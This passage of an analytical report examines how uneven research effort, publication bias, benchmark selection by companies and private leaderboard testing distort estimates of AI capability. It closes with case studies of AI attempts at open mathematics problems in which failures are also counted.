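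Research on satellite images has the opposite problem. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) counted 401 benchmarks across 152 papers, and most of the benchmarks appeared in only one or two papers. Over a third of the papers used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks used in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, although other teams had had little time to adopt the newest ones. A poor score on such a benchmark may reflect one team's only attempt, which is closer to 4 units of effort than to 40 in the effort model.

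In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million papers from across computer science, dating from 1990 to 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, while the shares of systems research and theory shrank. When researchers moved between these subfields, 54% of the moves were into AI. A subfield this large would attract many moves anyway, so AI's net gain of researchers in every year of the data is more telling.

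The field's attention also narrowed after 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Gini coefficient for keywords in papers' abstracts, which measures how unevenly the keywords are used, had been flat for decades but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over the next eight years. Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough draws researchers towards it and depletes the variety of ideas that the next one would need.

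Lu and colleagues have weaker evidence for this last step. They treat each noun in the abstracts as an idea, and count it as dead after three years without regular use. But a noun can disappear because a technique has a new name, or has become so standard that nobody mentions it. They also say that the data since 2022 are too limited for a definitive claim. The narrowing has better support, and it matters for the effort model because a thousand researchers who pursue one approach don't make a thousand independent attempts.

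### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

Deep neural networks, which now dominate AI, are also its best-known example of a dropped research programme. They took from the 1980s until the 2010s to become widely accepted, and Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, attributes the delay to hardware. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good.

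Neural networks lost that lottery for decades. They require enormous numbers of matrix multiplications, which ordinary processors were bad at because data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. The popular programming languages in AI, LISP and Prolog, suited rival approaches based on logical rules. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, turned out to do the multiplications well. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

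In the effort model, the graphics processors raised the rate. The early researchers' failures showed how hard it was to train neural networks on the computers of the time, but they were weak evidence of how neural networks would do on better ones.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, put more of the blame on benchmarks. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines, a rival method, seemed to do better on the benchmarks of the day, so researchers moved to them. Similarly, neural approaches to machine translation existed by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until neural systems became competitive around 2014. The two explanations are compatible, since unsuitable hardware led to poor scores, which drove researchers away.

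Both accounts rely on ideas that eventually succeeded, which is also a selection effect. Historians of AI seldom write about ideas that researchers were right to drop, and an idea that deserved a revival but never got one leaves no success for them to cite. Hooker admits that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her example is capsule networks, a design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that most AI research now uses. Capsule networks may be a poor idea, but slow training on those chips is not good evidence of that.

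*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the argument to the transformer. The transformer's main operations are large matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors, so it attracted more benchmarks, better tools and more money, which improved it further. Its dominance is therefore weaker evidence that the alternatives are worse, though the essay concedes that this does not show any alternative was better.

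### OpenAI and robotics

OpenAI has started and stopped work on robots more than once. In 2019 its robot hand solved a Rubik's cube after training in simulation. Two years later, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba revealed in the Weights & Biases podcast interview *What could make AI conscious?* that the company had closed its robotics team.

Zaremba's reason was a shortage of data. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reports him as saying that OpenAI could make huge progress wherever it had access to data, and that many other fields were rich in it. Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, quotes him as saying he still believed in the team's approach, which was to let the system generate its own data and learn from it by trial and error.

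OpenAI stopped working on robotics because it expected faster progress from using the same people and money elsewhere, not because it had concluded that robots could never learn manual skills. Its lack of robotics results in the following years therefore reflects that judgement more than the difficulty of the tasks. Others in the field continued. Physical Intelligence, which later completed most of Holson's household challenges, went on to collect the kind of data that Zaremba said was missing.

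OpenAI then returned to robotics. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, counted 27 robotics vacancies at the company in September 2026, up from 11 in May (*OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略*, 2026). The jobs included designing gears and motors, and running a permanent site where robots would produce training data. In October, chief executive Sam Altman said that the company was building a humanoid robot and that its "brain" was harder to make than its body (Parvez, *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, 2026).

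Less than a month later OpenAI broke up the team again. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company moved the researchers to other teams as its general-purpose models began to run robots. This may be the reverse of the first closure, because if a general model can control a robot, everyone who improves the model is also working on robotics. Measured by the size of its robotics team, OpenAI's effort would be zero after both closures. Job vacancies are a poor measure too, since they show what a company plans to do rather than what it has done.

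### Tasks that a machine can score

Some tasks attract effort because a computer can mark the answers. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This method needs a fast and reliable source of scores. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training AI for a task is proportional to the ease of checking solutions to it.

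Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- People agree on what counts as a good solution.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The score can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond marking them right or wrong.

A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Finding out whether a new diet benefits people would take years, far longer than proposing it. One of Wei's examples of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, worked on this problem by generating candidates, scoring them and building on the best.

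The mechanism is plausible and fits AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming. *AI as Normal Technology* similarly suggests that legal reasoning lags for lack of verifiers. But part of Wei's evidence is affected by the selection this report is about. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify, that AI has solved most of them, and that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The popular benchmarks therefore include almost no hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so we cannot tell from a high success rate on the rest whether verifiability made the difference.

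The stronger half of the law holds that AI will solve every task that is easy to verify and possible to solve. The second condition makes this claim hard to disprove. For example, a computer can quickly check any proposed solution to the NP-complete problems from the previous section, but if AI never finds a quick way to solve them, a defender of the law can say that the task was impossible. The word "proportional" in the law is also too exact, because Wei has no scale for verifiability.

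A score that is easy to compute can also misstate a model's ability. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems marked entirely by computer. Many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, and scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training.

People can also make a task easier to verify. Wei gives the example of a competition mathematics problem, which is trivial to mark once someone has written an answer key. Thorough tests do the same for a coding problem. So some tasks are hard to score partly because no one has done this work yet, although no answer key could settle whether a diet is healthy.

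The effect of unequal effort on a capability profile depends on how far gains on some tasks spread to others. Suppose developers spend 40 units of effort on tasks that a computer can score and 4 on tasks that it can't, with a rate of 0.05 for both. If none of the effort on scorable tasks carries over, AI solves 18% of the neglected tasks. If a quarter of it carries over, the neglected tasks receive the equivalent of 14 units and AI solves 50%. If all of it carries over, AI solves 89%. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at verifiable tasks, which implies that gains are far from fully shared, but he does not estimate how much carries over.

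Robots offer a partial test, because physical attempts are slow and expensive to repeat, and OpenAI's general models did not learn their skills mainly by moving objects. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 did very well on coarse robot tasks but succeeded only 10% of the time at fitting puzzle pieces together, which requires precise contact and control of force. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) adds that the GPT-6 Astra tests that led OpenAI to change its strategy took place in simulation. On this evidence, some of the gains carry over to planning a movement, but fewer carry over to controlling contact and force during it.

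A better test would be to train a model only on tasks that a computer can score, and have experts grade its work on other tasks before and after training, without knowing which version they are grading. Dividing the gain on the other tasks by the gain on the trained ones would show how much the improvement spreads. The test would be expensive because it needs expert graders, which is also why few people train on those other tasks.

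### What reweighting can and cannot correct

Benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to score, which makes AI look more capable overall than it is. Developers also train AI on those tasks, which makes it better at them.

Reweighting can reduce the first distortion. It means recomputing an average so that each kind of task counts by its share of the work one cares about. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of tasks that are easy to score and 30% of tasks that are hard to score. If 90% of a benchmark's tasks are easy to score, the model gets 75%. If only 20% of real work is easy to score, the reweighted average is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%, or 40%, so the benchmark overstates the model's success rate on real work by 35 percentage points.

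Reweighting makes the result less precise. If the benchmark has 100 tasks and only ten are hard to score, making those ten account for 80% of the result raises the standard error from about 4 points to about 12. The ten tasks must also be typical of hard-to-score tasks, and reweighting is impossible if the benchmark has no such tasks, as is the case for many occupations.

Reweighting the tasks doesn't change the gap between 80% and 30%, because the model really is better at one kind of task. A random sample of tasks would show the same gap. But the gap reflects both difficulty and past effort, so it doesn't prove that the weaker kind is inherently harder for AI. Separating the two requires knowing how much effort each kind received.

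The difference matters most for claims about the order in which AI masters skills. "AI is better at programming than at legal advice" can be true today and still be a poor guide to which other skills AI will master first, if developers move their effort. In the effort model, a neglected field with a rate of 0.05 is at 18% after 4 units of effort, far behind an equally hard field that has received 40. Another 40 units would take the neglected field to 89% and put it ahead.

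Money alone may not achieve this for tasks that are hard to score, because poor feedback lowers the rate as well as discouraging effort. With a rate of 0.01, the same 44 units of effort would solve only 36%. Some of that effort would be better spent on ways to check the work. This difficulty applies to MacAskill's proposal to subsidise AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation. A forecast can be scored clearly once the event has happened, but it can take years to learn whether a policy analysis was good.

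## How papers and model announcements report successes more than failures

Imagine two fields in which AI succeeds at 30% of the tasks that researchers attempt. In both, researchers report 90% of their successes, but they report 30% of their failures in the first field and only 5% in the second. After 1,000 attempts in each, the first field's papers show 270 successes and 210 failures, a success rate of 56%. The second field's papers show 270 successes and 35 failures, a rate of 89%. AI looks much better at the second field's tasks only because researchers there reported fewer of their failures.

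Reporting bias is the tendency to publish successes more often than failures. Correcting for it means dividing the apparent odds of success by the ratio of the reporting rate for successes to the reporting rate for failures, which is 3 in the first field and 18 in the second.

Medical researchers can measure how much more often successes are published than failures, because they enter many trials in a public register before the results are in. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones. Publishing positive results about twice as often makes a true success rate of 50% look like 67%. AI research has no comparable register, so the evidence about its unpublished failures is mostly indirect.

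### The best of several runs

A team can also overstate its results within a single project by repeating an experiment and reporting the best run. Luck affects scores because training starts from random settings and language models choose their words partly at random. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which changing only the starting value of the random number generator made a statistically significant difference to the scores of leading methods.

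If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two equally good runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54 above, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above. A model with a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly will average 70%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the best of 10 runs will average about 77%. On a test with 1,000 questions, the gain is only about two points.

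Pass@k scores also rise with repeated attempts, but readers can see the number of attempts, k. When a paper presents its best run as a typical one, readers can't see how many runs it was chosen from. The same kind of selection inflates the published result when ten teams independently try an idea and only the luckiest one publishes.

Reporting only the best run can distort comparisons between kinds of task, because some experiments are much cheaper to repeat than others. A programming team might report the best of 50 runs while a robotics team can afford only one. That would give programming an average advantage of more than two standard deviations of the variation between runs.

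### Machine learning for fluid equations

The most thorough study of reporting bias in a branch of machine learning covers research on solving the equations that describe how fluids such as air and water move. Engineers usually solve these equations with standard numerical methods, which divide space and time into small steps and can be slow. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster.

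McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related partial differential equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They searched the publications of 258 researchers and the articles citing two key papers, up to April 2023. Of 358 candidates, 82 qualified. Researchers claimed to beat the standard method in 76 of these articles (93%) and reported doing worse in only four.

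McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 comparisons were fair, using two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard method can run much faster on a coarser grid, so timing a less accurate neural network against a highly accurate solver is misleading. The second is to compare against an efficient standard method for the equation. They judged that 60 of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule and so used a "weak baseline".

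McGreivy and Hakim made these judgements themselves, but they emailed each article's authors to invite corrections. They received fifteen replies, six of which disagreed, and changed six of their 76 entries as a result.

They also repeated ten of the unfair comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven of them. One of the three exceptions was the most cited article of all, on a design called the Fourier neural operator. Its developers had claimed it was up to 1,000 times faster, but it was 7 times faster than a better solver running on a laptop.

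The re-runs allow a rough correction. McGreivy and Hakim considered the claims in 14 articles fair. If three in ten of the 60 unfair claims also held up, as in the re-runs, that would add 18. Machine learning would then have won in about 32 of the 82 articles, or 39%, instead of 93%. This is only an illustration, because the re-runs focused on highly cited work on simple problems. The estimate also leaves out any failures that researchers never published.

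### Evidence of the missing failures

McGreivy and Hakim looked for reports of failure in 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, all from articles citing one well-known success in the field. About 95% mentioned only positive results, 5% mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. These proportions would be surprising if researchers wrote up everything they tried, but researchers who cite a famous success may be unusually optimistic about the approach.

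McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 articles with 60 others about physics-informed neural networks, a popular method known to be slower than standard solvers. Speed relative to a standard solver appeared in the abstracts of 80% of the 76 articles and 8% of the other 60. They conclude that researchers highlight speed when it is favorable and otherwise leave it out.

The gap between 80% and 8% exaggerates this effect, because articles had to compare speeds somewhere to be included in the first group but not in the second. Of the seven articles in the second group that reported speed, five (71%) did so in the abstract, which is not far from 80%.

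The other 53 articles did not report relative speed, even though the researchers had used a standard solver to check the network's accuracy and must have noticed how long it took. Some may have thought the result too well known to mention. Whatever the reason, someone who collected speed comparisons from these papers would miss most of the unfavourable ones.

A later paper, *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026), compares neural networks with standard solvers suited to each problem. It finds that the networks are most competitive when low or moderate accuracy is enough, but standard solvers do better when users need high accuracy. *Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026) finds that the networks become more worthwhile as problems get harder, so the simple problems in McGreivy and Hakim's re-runs may have understated the networks' value.

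Reported speed-ups also often leave out the computing time needed to prepare the network. If generating the training data and training the network take as long as C runs of the standard solver, and the trained network is s times faster than that solver, it saves time overall only after C / (1 − 1/s) uses. With C = 1,500, that means 1,750 uses for a network that is 7 times faster and about 1,503 for one that is 440 times faster, so the threshold depends far more on the preparation time than on the speed-up. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports that a 440-fold speed-up in the original work on the Fourier neural operator falls to about 1.5-fold when the comparison includes the whole job.

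### Estimating the bias from published results

Published results sometimes show signs that other results are missing. Training a model on data from more patients should usually make its diagnoses more accurate, or at least no less accurate. But in published studies that use machine learning to detect brain disorders, reported accuracy tends to fall as the number of patients rises. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) use this reversal in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* to estimate the models' true accuracy.

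They model the accuracy that a team observes with n patients as:

observed accuracy = A + α × n^β + noise

A is the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data. The first two terms add up to the true accuracy, which rises towards A as n grows because α and β are negative. The noise has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n, so results from small studies vary more. Its average is positive and also proportional to 1/√n, because teams that repeatedly adjust a model against the same test data fit quirks of those data. Finally, a team publishes only if its observed accuracy exceeds some threshold.

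In one of their simulated examples, true accuracy is about 65% with 20 patients and 77% with 1,000. If only results of at least 78% are published, average published accuracy is about 86% for the small studies and 80% for the large ones. The small studies reach 78% only when chance raises their measured accuracy well above their true accuracy, while the large ones are already close to it. Published accuracy therefore falls as studies get larger, even though true accuracy rises.

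Saidi and colleagues work backwards from such a record, looking for the curve that would best explain it after selection. The method recovered the true curve in simulations. They then applied it to real studies based mainly on brain scans, and compared the estimated limit A with the result of a later, larger study:

| Condition | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in the larger study | People in the larger study |
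|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The larger study's result falls inside the interval for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia but well below it for autism, where much of the optimism seems to remain after the correction. Three comparisons are too few to show how reliable the method is, especially since the larger studies may also be biased.

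Part of the downward slope could also arise because larger studies face a harder task. A small study may recruit similar patients from one hospital and scan them all on one machine, while a large one combines many hospitals and a wider range of patients. Accuracy would then fall with study size even if researchers published every result. The model cannot account for this because it uses a single learning curve for the whole field.

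### Reviewing studies without seeing the results

If reviewers favour successes, one remedy is to have them judge papers without seeing the results. Gencoglu and colleagues propose that researchers submit a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Reviewers suggest improvements and decide whether to accept the paper before the researchers run the experiments. The journal or conference then publishes the paper whatever the results. Other fields call this a registered report. It also stops researchers from inventing a hypothesis to fit their results, a practice known as HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known").

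*Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) recommends a lighter version of the registered report for research on search engines and similar systems. The researchers finish the study first, but reviewers read the paper without its results and decide whether to accept it in principle, then see the full paper in a second round. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar process for machine learning in general. Two-stage review is quicker than a registered report, but bias can return in the second round, when a reviewer who sees that the study failed may suddenly find fault with its methods.

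The evidence that registered reports work comes mostly from psychology. *Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, against 96% of ordinary papers. It is hard to believe that psychologists are right that often, but some of the gap may reflect the choice of questions, since researchers may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt or for checks on other people's findings.

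Gencoglu and colleagues admit that machine learning has too few good reviewers to put every paper through their process. Karl and colleagues note that registering studies in advance has not caught on despite workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and they partly blame the field's fast pace. By the time reviewers approve a plan to test a language model, its developer may have replaced the model.

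Hiding results from reviewers also does nothing about papers that nobody writes. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments which found that about two-thirds of the null results were never written up. A fairer review process would gradually change researchers' habits if they had expected rejection, but not if they had simply lost interest.

### Arguments over publishing failures

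Karl and colleagues want machine learning conferences to welcome negative results, meaning mainly new methods that fail to beat existing ones. Their main argument is efficiency. Without a record of failures, teams waste money and computing power on ideas that others have already tried. They answer four objections:

- **Negative results would lower the quality of research.** They agree that the average success is probably more valuable than the average failure, but think reviewers can pick out the valuable failures.
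- **A failure may reflect only a bug or poor tuning.** They reply that a success may likewise come from lucky settings or a convenient choice of data.
- **Reviewers would find some other shortcut for judging papers, such as fashionable topics.** They reply that reviewers already use such shortcuts.
- **Only certain kinds of failure would reach publication.** They say that the same is true of successes.

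The second reply is only half right, because one genuine success proves that a method can work. A single failure proves little, and failures matter mainly for estimating how often the method works.

The fourth objection is more serious for measuring AI's abilities. Karl and colleagues advise reviewers to favour surprising failures because there is little point in publishing an obvious one. That makes sense for a journal with busy readers, but a success rate calculated from successes and surprising failures would still be too high. The true rate depends on the total number of attempts, including the dull failures. A one-line entry in a public register would be enough for most of them.

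Lee argues that language models have made such records more useful, because they can search thousands of failures that nobody has time to read. He still opposes publishing everything, since many careless reports could be worse than none. He would sort failures by whether the method was flawed, the idea was wrong, or nobody can tell which. He has not tested this scheme, and he acknowledges that researchers have little incentive to help competitors by publishing their own failures.

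AI systems may also absorb the bias. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) points out that the scientific literature is training data for AI systems that now help with research, so a system may learn that most experiments succeed. Lee proposes a test in which language models estimate the chances of several hundred completed clinical trials from the information available at the start. If he is right, the models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed.

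### What companies highlight when they release a model

Much of what the public knows about AI's abilities comes from company announcements, which are not peer reviewed. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found 231 different benchmarks named in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

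The variety of benchmarks makes it easy for every company to look like the leader. Suppose two equally good models each beat the other on 10 of 20 benchmarks. If each developer announces only its wins, both models appear to win every time, and readers have no shared benchmark on which to compare them.

Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI switched its label from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Calling it a reasoning test is defensible, since programming requires reasoning. But a reader who compares AI's progress in "reasoning" with its progress in "coding" may be comparing scores from the same benchmark.

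The selection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and science. Baack and colleagues place ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks at least partly under mathematics, and only three under coding. One of the ten, GPQA Diamond, consists of questions on chemistry, physics and biology, so the count for mathematics is slightly too high. In five popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning that they also examined, 30% of the questions were on science, including mathematics, 7% on law, and 3% on art and design. In Humanity's Last Exam, 41% of the questions are mathematical.

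This doesn't prove that companies hide bad scores. Baack and colleagues saw only the results that developers chose to announce. They also excluded the longer technical documents that accompany many models, where some of the missing scores may appear.

The variety has several innocent explanations. The sample includes models for images, audio and video, which need their own tests. About 60% of the benchmarks dated from 2024 or 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. Companies also have good reason to replace saturated benchmarks.

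Saturation explains why companies eventually stop reporting a benchmark, but not why competitors highlight different ones in the same year. Companies also didn't always drop old tests promptly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Seven still included results on MMLU, a 2020 benchmark that developers of several leading models later dropped.

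Outside researchers could test the innocent explanations for omitting benchmarks by running those benchmarks themselves, since anyone who pays can use most released models. If saturation is the main reason for an omission, the model should score close to the maximum on the omitted benchmarks. If companies are picking favourable results, the model should do worse against its rivals on the omitted benchmarks than on the reported ones.

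Companies also increasingly test their models on benchmarks they created or helped create. Baack and colleagues counted 36 such benchmarks, more than half of them published in 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A company may build a benchmark because no good one exists, but it also knows better than outsiders what its models do well.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In one case, involving the website Chatbot Arena, outsiders saw results that companies had not announced. Visitors to the site enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Companies often advertise a high place in the site's rankings.

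*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of these contests collected between January and March 2025. It found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model under false names and could then publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The study found no private tests by universities. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

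Choosing the best of 27 versions raises the score by an amount that depends on how widely the scores vary, which is known as the best-of-k effect. Singh and colleagues estimated this effect by simulation, but their article gives two different results. A summary puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text puts it at about 50 points from 20. If scores are normally distributed, the first result implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

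The website's operators replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. The operators also deny favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test several versions and that Cohere itself had tested nine, counting models that handle images.

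Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real website, entering two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The operators objected that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Both sides are right, because the gap is noise and a company that can enter several copies and keep the highest score benefits from that noise.

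Fresh votes remove that kind of luck, as the operators say, but an advantage remains when the versions really differ. In a second experiment, two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The margins of error overlap here too, but if part of the gap is real, the better version will keep its lead however many people vote. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps companies meet the preferences of millions of people.

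The version of a model that wins the most votes on a leaderboard may not be the best at other tasks, or even the one that the public gets. When Llama 4 came out, Meta had customised the version on the leaderboard to appeal to human voters. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the public version separately.

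Private testing also gives companies training data. When Singh and colleagues increased their test versions from one to three, their share of the website's requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on data from the website, and its success rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that an AI system marks ArenaHard, so the result does not show how human voters would respond. The trained model improved little on other kinds of task, which suggests that a company can rise in this sort of ranking without a matching gain in general ability.

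The website, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that a score from private testing is preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release, which reduces the effect of luck. But developers may still test several versions in private, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of versions, for example at three at a time. Publishing the scores would show how many versions a company had tried and how much their scores varied, which readers need to know to judge how much selection raised the winning score.

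## AI on open mathematics problems, with the failures counted

Several groups now test AI on lists of mathematics problems fixed in advance and report the failures along with the successes. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems on one list and 70% of those on another. The first list consists of conjectures (statements neither proved nor disproved), most of which specialists had worked on for decades. The second consists of questions that mathematicians had recently answered in 12 pages or fewer.

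### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or popularised more than a thousand problems, many of them about whole numbers or networks of points and lines. One, from 1931, concerns sets of n different whole numbers in which no two groups add up to the same total. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest of them is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

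Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős problems in early 2023. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten, and he thought he might be the only person to use his website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the collection at 1,217 problems, of which 652 were still unsolved.

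The website became a test of AI because its list of problems is long and public, and because a truly unsolved problem has no published answer for a model to copy. But the website's "open" label meant little more than that a mathematician had looked for a solution and not found one. In October 2025, GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the website still listed as open.

On 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved a tightened version of problem 728, more or less by itself. Another AI tool, Aristotle, then translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

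### Tao's warnings

The mathematician Terence Tao confirmed that result and warned people not to read too much into it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises his reasons. The hardest Erdős problems are vastly harder than the easiest, and mathematicians have paid little attention to many of the easy ones. A problem may therefore have stood open for 50 years with almost no effort spent on it. Failures are also rarely made public, so the announcements don't show how often AI succeeds.

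Tao noticed that the solutions with the most AI involvement tended to be the simplest, and he attributed this partly to selection. A system that works without human help can attempt hundreds of obscure problems and solve the few easy ones. He estimated that AI could solve 1 to 2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal help. At 1.5%, attempting 650 problems would produce about ten solutions, enough for regular reports of success.

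Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tried to record the missing failures by building a public database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the database showed success rates of 1 to 2% in January 2026, mostly on easier problems. These rates may be too high, because the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, uses "solved" for any attempt in which the model claimed a solution, whether or not a mathematician had checked it.

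Tao returned to the subject in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In the written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he complains of "severe reporting bias — successes are announced and failures are not". Announcements also often omit the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. He writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template, with blanks for the tools, expense, supervision, tasks, fields, success rate and quality. People may disagree about the claim only because they have filled in the blanks differently.

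An OpenAI announcement from that August shows why the number of failures matters. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that each result had reportedly cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous Mastodon account, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the team had tried about 500. If that is true, and the failures cost as much as the successes, the cost per result, counting failures, would be closer to $100,000 than $2,000.

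### Three lists with a known denominator

Three projects in 2026 avoided this by settling the list of problems first. George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on every Erdős problem statement then in Formal Conjectures, a public library of conjectures written in Lean. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, collects, in batches of ten, research questions that the contributors have solved but not yet published. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of conjectures that Bloom picked from his website.

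| Project | List | How the problems got onto it | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 formal statements | Contributors had already written them in Lean | 9 (2.5%) |
| First Proof, second round | 10 research questions | Mathematicians had solved them but not published the answers | 7 (70%), by at least one of four systems |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open conjectures | Bloom judged them the hardest and most interesting | 2 (3%), by the best of five models |

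The first row shows that people can disagree about what to count even when the list of problems is fixed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) found that the nine successes belong to only seven problems, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes weaker or stronger variants. The agent settled four of the seven beyond dispute. Whether it solved a fifth depends on how one reads the word "density" in the question. The last two remain open, since the agent settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other. The 353 statements likewise cover fewer than 353 problems, so neither 9/353 nor 4/353 is exactly the success rate per problem.

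First Proof uses human judges instead of Lean. In the second round, its organisers ran four AI systems on the ten questions, and thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing where they came from. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that in the first round, OpenAI published attempts at all ten questions and considered at least five likely to be correct, but experts found an error in one it had been confident about.

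The figure of seven out of ten gives AI credit for a question if any of the four systems passed. That is a reasonable way to find out what AI can do, but a user with a single system should expect less. The third round, in October, reported the systems separately. First Proof (2026) gives these results:

- ProofCouncil, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra with far more computing than a single query, answered nine of the ten questions correctly, at a total cost of $1,888.
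- GPT-6 Astra by itself answered seven, for $36.
- A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, answered none, for about $2,000.

Every question was answered correctly by at least one system. AI therefore scored ten out of ten under roughly the counting method used in the second round, although plain GPT-6 Astra missed three. Ten questions is also a very small sample. A system with a true success rate of 50% would get seven or more right in about one round in six.

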